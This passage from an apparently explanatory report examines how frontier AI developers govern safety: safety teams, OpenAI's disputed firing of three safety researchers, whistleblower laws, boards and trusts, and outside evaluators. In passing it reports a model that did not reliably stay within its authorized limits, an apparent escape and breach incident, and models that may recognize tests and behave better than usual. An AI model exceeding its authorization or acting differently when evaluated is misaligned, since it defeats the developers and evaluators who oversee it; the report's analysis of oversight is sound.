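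Management can also weaken a safety team without rejecting its advice. It sets the team's budget, including computing power for experiments, controls access to unreleased models and internal records, and decides whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Knowing this, some safety staff will soften a finding or choose a less awkward question without being asked. Staff may also own shares in the company. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

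A chief executive might answer that companies don't pay for safety teams in order to ignore them, and that the team has influence because the people who build the models trust its members as colleagues. This is partly right, since engineers may tell a colleague about a half-understood problem that they would hide from an inspector. But this trust depends on management's goodwill, which is most likely to run out when following the team's advice would be expensive.

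### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has the best-documented record, partly because many people have left the company. In July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their departures.

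Leike explained his reasons on X, in a post that Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES* reproduces from a news report. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for [computing resources]". Leike gave no figures and was a party to the dispute, so his post doesn't establish how much of the 20 percent the team received. It does show that outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such a promise, because only people who work there can see how it allocates its computers.

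The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 without announcing it and moved him to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to become, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread the team's work across several groups and put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group.

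A company can reorganize its safety teams without cutting them. Specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner than a separate department would. But when several groups share the work, it is less clear who should object to a launch, and new leaders need time to learn which of last year's promises still matter. OpenAI's spokesperson argued that one-year terms on the advisory group balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Such short terms also mean that members may leave soon after they learn to spot problems.

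These changes didn't leave OpenAI unable to act on its own tests, as the slowdown of Astra in August 2026 showed.

The following month, OpenAI made a more expensive decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI acted on this finding without a regulator or court forcing it to.

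It prevailed in unusually good conditions, though. OpenAI had just paused training and tool use for its most capable models, lawmakers were writing letters, and another escape would have been a disaster for the company. OpenAI was also selling the earlier Astra, so it had something to offer customers in the meantime. The two employees who asked for better monitoring before July had none of these advantages. The two cases suggest that OpenAI's leadership takes inconvenient findings more seriously once the public has seen what can go wrong.

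### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Reading this reasoning is one of the few ways to see why an AI agent did something. During the summer, people at several companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer but write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorized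 him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

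The three fired researchers report different explanations from OpenAI. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express quotes in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

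Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI faulted her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and reported the mistake as soon as she opened a sensitive message. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they add in the letter that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

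OpenAI rejects this version. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. The company denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says it keeps individual employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself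 the problem.

The central facts remain in dispute. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly established who gave The Information its story, and Greenblatt denies that he did. No public evidence proves that the researchers' safety work motivated the decision. The disappearing messages don't resolve the dispute. Korbak reasonably describes the setting as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, but it also removed a record that might have cleared the researchers or supported the company.

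OpenAI has good reason to protect its designs. Anthropic has given METR's staff access much like an employee's, but still excludes model architectures because the risk of leaks is high. Employment privacy can also make it hard for a company to defend a justified dismissal. But the three people OpenAI fired together were prominent internal critics, and they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. An outsider can reasonably be suspicious of OpenAI without being sure that it is lying.

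Their former colleagues could become more cautious without knowing which account is true. Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI staff were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be rational as long as the rules are unclear. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi considers clear and good rules a key early test of whether OpenAI means what it says. The company expressed support for the letter's main recommendations, but thezvi points out that it would have done so whether or not it meant it.

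The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

### Resigning in protest

An employee who disagrees with a decision can also leave and explain why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left and explained his reasons in September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face breach. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely and drew lawmakers' attention. Soon afterward, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research.

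It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown. Wang, who helped organize support for the idea, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at frontier developers. Coxon gave up his job and his access, which the signatories kept, but his departure reached an audience that the letter had not.

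Resigning is a poor way to stop a particular release. Someone who leaves can usually describe a general danger, but explaining exactly which safeguard failed might break a confidentiality agreement or show attackers where to look. The company also loses someone who might have objected to a later release. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the year after Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023. Those most willing to leave over safety were probably also among the most likely to argue about it while they were there.

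### Job security modeled on independent agencies

Caputo proposes making it harder for management to control safety staff. He models this on US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed pays its costs out of interest on securities it owns. A president who wants lower interest rates before an election therefore has little to threaten them with.

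At OpenAI, Caputo would apply this to the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. The board would have to approve appointments, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work whether or not the company kept growing. He wrote in 2024, but his main complaint holds because OpenAI's leadership still appoints the advisory group. Directors are supposed to check the chief executive, but they depend on information from people the chief executive has chosen.

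These protections would help a safety lead who wants to tell the board that a classifier has failed. They would help less in a dispute like the one in October, because protection "for cause" still allows dismissal for misconduct, which is what OpenAI alleged. The protection is weak if management decides whether the misconduct happened, but if the board or an outside arbitrator decides, the company at least has to present its evidence to someone it doesn't control. The protections would also need to cover more people, because Caputo's proposal names two groups and much of OpenAI's safety research happens outside them.

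A separate fund for the safety team has a similar gap, because money can't always buy the computing power that Leike's team complained about lacking. The most sensitive work has to run on the company's own machines. A reserved share of those machines would help the team more than cash, provided the board could check that the team received it.

Caputo admits that protected staff could slow decisions and use resources that might otherwise go into useful products. In the release-day case, a safety lead with a secure job and no sales target might insist on three weeks even if a narrower release would be almost as safe. US courts have also become less willing to accept independent agencies, for much the same reason. Caputo replies that a president at least serves the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good, so there is more reason to insulate the people responsible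 for safety. He doesn't think internal protections are enough, though, and still wants outside regulation. OpenAI's history supports him. Its board, which would guarantee the staff's independence under his plan, tried to remove the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days and the board was being replaced.

### Legal protection for staff who speak

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. This was a problem for the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal yet. The signatories also objected to broad confidentiality agreements.

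Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had put his $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. He was lucky that reporters were interested, because the law offered him little help.

California's SB 53 closed part of this gap at the start of 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a concern, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also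 run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That could matter a great deal in cases like that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation.

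But SB 53 protects only certain reports to certain people. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so it wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee who messages someone at Redwood Research. A complaint to a manager might qualify if it concerns a specific enough catastrophic danger. A warning that a new design will make all future models harder to monitor may not be specific enough. A non-disparagement agreement can't block a protected report to the Attorney General, but SB 53 doesn't stop a company from asking departing staff not to criticize it in public.

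The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill, would extend protection across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. It would cover current and former employees and contractors. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would have to prove only that they acted in good faith, not that anyone broke the law. The bill counts a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety as a violation in itself, which would help with risks that no other law addresses. Employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

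*Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the bill had not passed as of November 5, 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers and that an exit poll suggested AI had influenced many voters. This may improve the bill's chances, but it had already stalled despite bipartisan support.

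### The safety team on release day

In the release-day case, the safety lead takes Monday's failed test to the chief executive and recommends waiting. If the chief executive agrees, the internal process has worked, much as it seems to have with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the chief executive disagrees, the lead's options depend on what the company and the legislature arranged beforehand.

If a safeguard fails a test a month before the next board meeting, the chief audit executive at a company with internal audit could call the head of the board's audit committee right away. A yearly audit would not help at that point, but an earlier audit of governance could have noticed the gap between board meetings and recommended a rule, such as reporting every failed safeguard test to a named director within 24 hours. Under such a rule, the safety lead would report the failure as a matter of routine and wouldn't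 have to choose between staying loyal and raising the alarm.

Caputo's protections would make the decision less risky for the lead's career, but they wouldn't give the lead a veto. The company could grant one by writing into its framework that no model is released while a required safeguard is failing unless the board votes for an exception. That would move the decision away from the people who will miss their sales targets if the release is delayed. It would also require about 12 directors, most with other jobs, to understand a classifier test before Friday.

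If SB 53 covered the company, a member of the safety team could also go to the Attorney General. Because the model can help a novice toward a biological weapon and the company's own framework forbids its release, the employee would have a strong claim to protection. The state could investigate and later seek a penalty. But the company would still release the model on Friday unless the chief executive or the board changed their mind.

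## Boards, trusts and non-profit owners

Unlike a safety team, a board of directors can order management to hold a model back and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. How useful these powers are depends partly on who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any directors who turned against him. OpenAI gave a non-profit the right to choose its directors, and Anthropic gave a trust the right to choose most of its own.

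### To whom directors owe their duties

In an ordinary company under Delaware law, which governs most large US corporations, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before making decisions and act in good faith for the company's benefit. They may spend heavily on safeguards if they believe this will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments. But they may not openly sacrifice shareholders' returns to make the public safer.

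Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the company's structure. The law doesn't set how much profit a PBC should give up for its public benefit, so directors have wide discretion to favor either one. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so an outsider harmed by a company's model can't sue over it. At a listed PBC, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

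A non-profit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and the power to sue them for abandoning it rests mainly with the state attorney general.

### The duty to monitor

Directors can also breach their duties by failing to pay attention. The rule comes from a 1996 ruling on a shareholder suit against the directors of Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings it important information. Delaware's supreme court adopted the rule ten years later. Directors are liable if they never set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

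Shareholders almost always lost these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, managers had received several contamination reports, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject or require managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it.

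Two years later, a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was in charge of aircraft safety, that employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors, and that the board had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let them proceed with claims that the board had failed to set up a system for overseeing safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors' insurers settled the case before trial for $237.5 million. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to sue separately.

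Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are probably about as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A cautious board would therefore put a committee in charge of them, discuss them on a fixed schedule and make sure directors can learn of a failed test without relying on the chief executive, for instance through internal audit. Directors who did nothing after an event like the Hugging Face breach would be in the same position as Boeing's board after the first crash.

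But the duty doesn't require any particular level of safety. Directors who read about the 40 successful attacks in the release-day case, discussed them and approved the launch would have monitored the risk, even if they judged it badly. Courts have also been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risks when the company broke no law.

SB 53 weakens that defense because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when that would be profitable. A board that approved a release its framework forbids would therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that underestimated a threat. The board could still change the framework first, since the law only requires the developer to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

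### November 2023

Until 2025, OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the business outright. Investors had no vote on its members, and OpenAI had warned them to view their investment as something like a donation. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and lost control of the company within five days.

- On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as his interim replacement. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public.
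- On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and talks began.
- On Sunday, the talks failed. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft announced around midnight that it would hire Altman and Brockman.
- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the removal, signed it too.
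- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, credits the reversal to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace. Microsoft provided the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and already had a license to its technology, so its job offers allowed the staff to leave together and continue much the same work. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Few investors would have gone ahead if the company was collapsing. The board had given no detailed reason for its decision, so even employees who worried about safety had no specific danger to weigh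 against these incentives.

It is less clear that the board acted out of concern for safety. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that it reportedly did, at least in part. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, found a breakdown of trust and concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts may be compatible, because a board can stop trusting its main source of information without having found an unsafe product. But given these accounts, the episode is better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about blocking a dangerous model.

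### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to raise capital more easily. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the Foundation also received a stake worth about $130 billion at the time.

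The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before they allowed this to go ahead. The most important, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. This is stricter than the balancing that public benefit corporation law normally requires of directors.

The Safety and Security Committee, a panel of four that can halt a release it finds unsafe, has much of the responsibility for keeping that promise. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information it receives. The other three members also sit on the company's board. Altman left the committee in 2024.

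Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 didn't settle the question. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Neither *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) nor *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions the committee. Management may have acted before the committee had to, or the committee may have insisted on the delay in private. There appears to be no public record of the committee stopping a release. Confidentiality probably makes its discussions franker, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee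 objects often or never.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the restructuring solved the problem of 2023. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board and that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were. The first complaint weakens the second, since directors who owe their seats to the chief executive are unlikely to do anything drastic, but Fried says their successors might. He also thinks OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure hinders a stock market listing.

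### Who can enforce OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor who now runs a competing AI company, sued to enforce OpenAI's mission. He sought damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reports that an antitrust question remained open.

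The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but it showed how easily a private enforcer can fail. A non-profit may drift from its mission over many years, so a donor who waits for proof risks missing the deadline to sue, while one who sues early may have little evidence. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a brief in which former employees also objected to the change, but a brief only gives the court arguments to consider.

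That leaves the two attorneys general as the most credible enforcers. They can rely on a written agreement, and shareholders cannot vote them out. But they are elected officials with many other duties, and they learn about a safety decision only if someone tells them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and designed a different arrangement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, Class T, which pays no dividends and is used mainly to elect and remove directors. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and Ben Bernanke, the former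 chair of the Federal Reserve, joined more recently.

The Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The directors can do both, and the Trust can replace a majority of them if they don't.

Anthropic's Trust has appointed directors including Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* A drug company executive knows a lot about testing a dangerous product before selling it, but neither man built his career in AI, so both depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

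The company has also kept ways to change the Trust without the Trust's consent. Under the original design, a supermajority of shareholders could do so, and the required majority grew as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked.

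Fried sees the same provision as the arrangement's main strength. He thinks trustees who know investors can remove them will push for more caution, but not so much that investors revolt. This may well prevent another November 2023, but it also means the Trust is weakest when safety costs investors the most.

There is no public record of the Trust overruling management. It probably had one good opportunity to do so in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes, but the trustees' advice isn't public.

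### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Directors of listed companies usually face the risk that shareholders will vote against them, but Anthropic has largely removed that risk. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust.

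The listing also seems to have changed who can override the Trust. According to thezvi, the founders can now do so together with the employees, who hold a special class of shares that can vote on certain matters. If this reading is right, power has moved from outside investors toward the people whose decisions the Trust is meant to check. Founders who care about safety may be better guardians than a pension fund. But the Trust would be of little use against a founder who had stopped caring about safety and still had the staff's support, as Altman had in 2023.

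Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance.

The founders can come under financial pressure without anyone casting a vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei at the end of September. They were worth nearly $24 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If the share price fell 5 percent after a delayed launch, he would lose about $1.2 billion on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have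 pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. That makes the loss less personal, though a founder might mind losing money meant for charity just as much.

The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which raised roughly $105 billion more, so it can easily afford a three-week delay. But it could not keep these commitments for long without fast-growing revenue, so a pause of a year or two would be a much harder decision for any board, whoever elected it.

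### Is a power useless if it could destroy the company?

Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict, because both raise billions from people who want profits and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They base their warning on Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next months, though other factors may also have affected its share price. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights.

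On this view, the OpenAI directors of 2023 did the same to themselves. They lost their seats, Altman stayed, and several prominent safety researchers later left.

A hypothetical calculation shows when dismissing a chief executive increases the risk of disaster. Suppose directors think a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster under the present chief executive and a 2 percent chance under a more careful one. If they dismiss the chief executive and the staff walk out, the staff will build the model at a company with weaker safeguards, where the chance is 8 percent. If a walkout is 60 percent likely, dismissal raises the overall risk from 5 percent to 5.6 percent (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8). Dismissal reduces the risk only if a walkout is less than 50 percent likely. If delaying the release would also lower the risk to 2 percent, but with a 5 percent chance of provoking a walkout, the overall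 risk would be 2.3 percent.

So the objection is much stronger against dismissal than against delay. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 without anything like the revolt of 2023. However, management supported those decisions, and a board that overruled management would face more resistance. The board also needs to be able to threaten dismissal in case the chief executive ignores its veto. Directors can make a walkout less likely by explaining their reasons, which the 2023 board mostly failed to do, and by having a successor ready whom the staff respect. The workforce would also be different, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter calling for a slowdown.

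Hwang and Lund (2025) list successful companies that non-profits control, including Carlsberg, Rolex and Hershey. These examples offer limited reassurance about AI developers, because a foundation that owns a brewery seldom has to choose between its mission and beer sales. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* reports that Fried and Reiter dismiss Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk as precedents for a similar reason, because the conflict between guardians and investors is much more severe at OpenAI.

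### Advisory and oversight boards

A company can also ask outsiders for advice without giving them any control over directors. Google announced an external council on AI ethics in 2019 and shut it down about a week later, after protests over two of its members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the head of a drone company. Axon, which makes Tasers, kept its ethics board for longer. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) reports that nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon then paused the project. The members had more influence by resigning publicly than by advising the company, but they could resign only once.

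Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a separate trust, has real but narrow authority. Its rulings on whether a particular post stays up are binding. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 broader recommendations, of which Meta has adopted roughly three-quarters in whole or in part. The adoption figure is the Board's own and counts small concessions and major policy changes equally. In January 2025 Meta loosened its content rules and ended its US fact-checking program, and the Board later criticized the company for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure.

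Yoshino and Lemos recommend similar bodies for frontier developers. They want funding the company can't withdraw, members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause, and decisions published with reasons. The company would have to respond publicly even to non-binding advice. They also want members from many countries and a standard the company can't change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

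Anthropic's Trust falls short of these conditions. Yoshino and Lemos point out that its governing agreement is not public and that trustees serve for only one year. OpenAI's committee doesn't publish its reasons either. Yet both bodies have more power over a release than the Oversight Board has over Meta's products. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, so its willingness to obey is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an order that cost it $150 million. Publication is also harder for AI, because a reasoned decision about a weak classifier could help attackers, but a developer could publish the decision once its engineers had fixed the problem.

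### The board on release day

In the release-day case, the full board doesn't meet for a month, but directors can hold a call within hours if someone tells them about the failed test. A small committee makes this much easier. OpenAI's committee has four members and Anthropic's has two. All six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to have board committees.

Suppose the safety lead reaches the committee's chair on Tuesday. At a company organized like OpenAI, the committee could halt Friday's launch without asking the rest of the board, and the conditions of 2025 would require it to disregard the lost $150 million. At a company organized like Anthropic, the four directors elected by the Trust could outvote the other three. The trustees couldn't stop the launch themselves, and replacing directors before Friday would be a drastic response to a fault that engineers may fix in three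 weeks. An adviser with no vote could only warn the chief executive or resign. Meta's Oversight Board normally has up to 90 days to decide a case, and a body that worked at that pace would rule long after the launch.

To understand the result, the directors would still need to ask whether the 40 successful attacks gave real help toward a weapon, and whether a narrower release would remove most of the danger. If only the chief executive answers these questions, the committee is relying on the person it is supposed to check. It should also hear separately from the safety lead, and ideally from its own technical expert.

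A committee that stops the launch may anger the chief executive and lose the company some customers, but it probably won't threaten the company's survival. If the committee approves the launch, the minutes should record what the directors knew and why they went ahead. After an accident, shareholders' lawyers would ask for those minutes. If SB 53 covers the company, they would also check whether the directors had knowingly approved a release that the company's own framework forbade.

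## Outside evaluators and what they may see and publish

Outside evaluators can give a second account to a board committee that gets its facts from the chief executive. The value of that account depends on what the developer lets the evaluators see and what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, but on very different terms.

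### What each kind of access can establish

Anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard fails, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it holds, because another tester may later find wording that works. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the conditions under which a company ran its own tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

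Some evaluators get access to models before release. OpenAI has arranged this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 the tests covered autonomy, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. At first, such access gave the public little assurance. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, did early work on GPT-4 and Claude, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains why that work should not be called an audit. METR was bound by non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access an audit would need, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would influence the models' release.

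Testing only the finished model also misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, concludes that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

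Internal access helps with all three problems. An evaluator inside the company can test versions of a model from the middle of training, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, and check the monitoring records. But the developer may limit the evaluator to material relevant to one narrow question.

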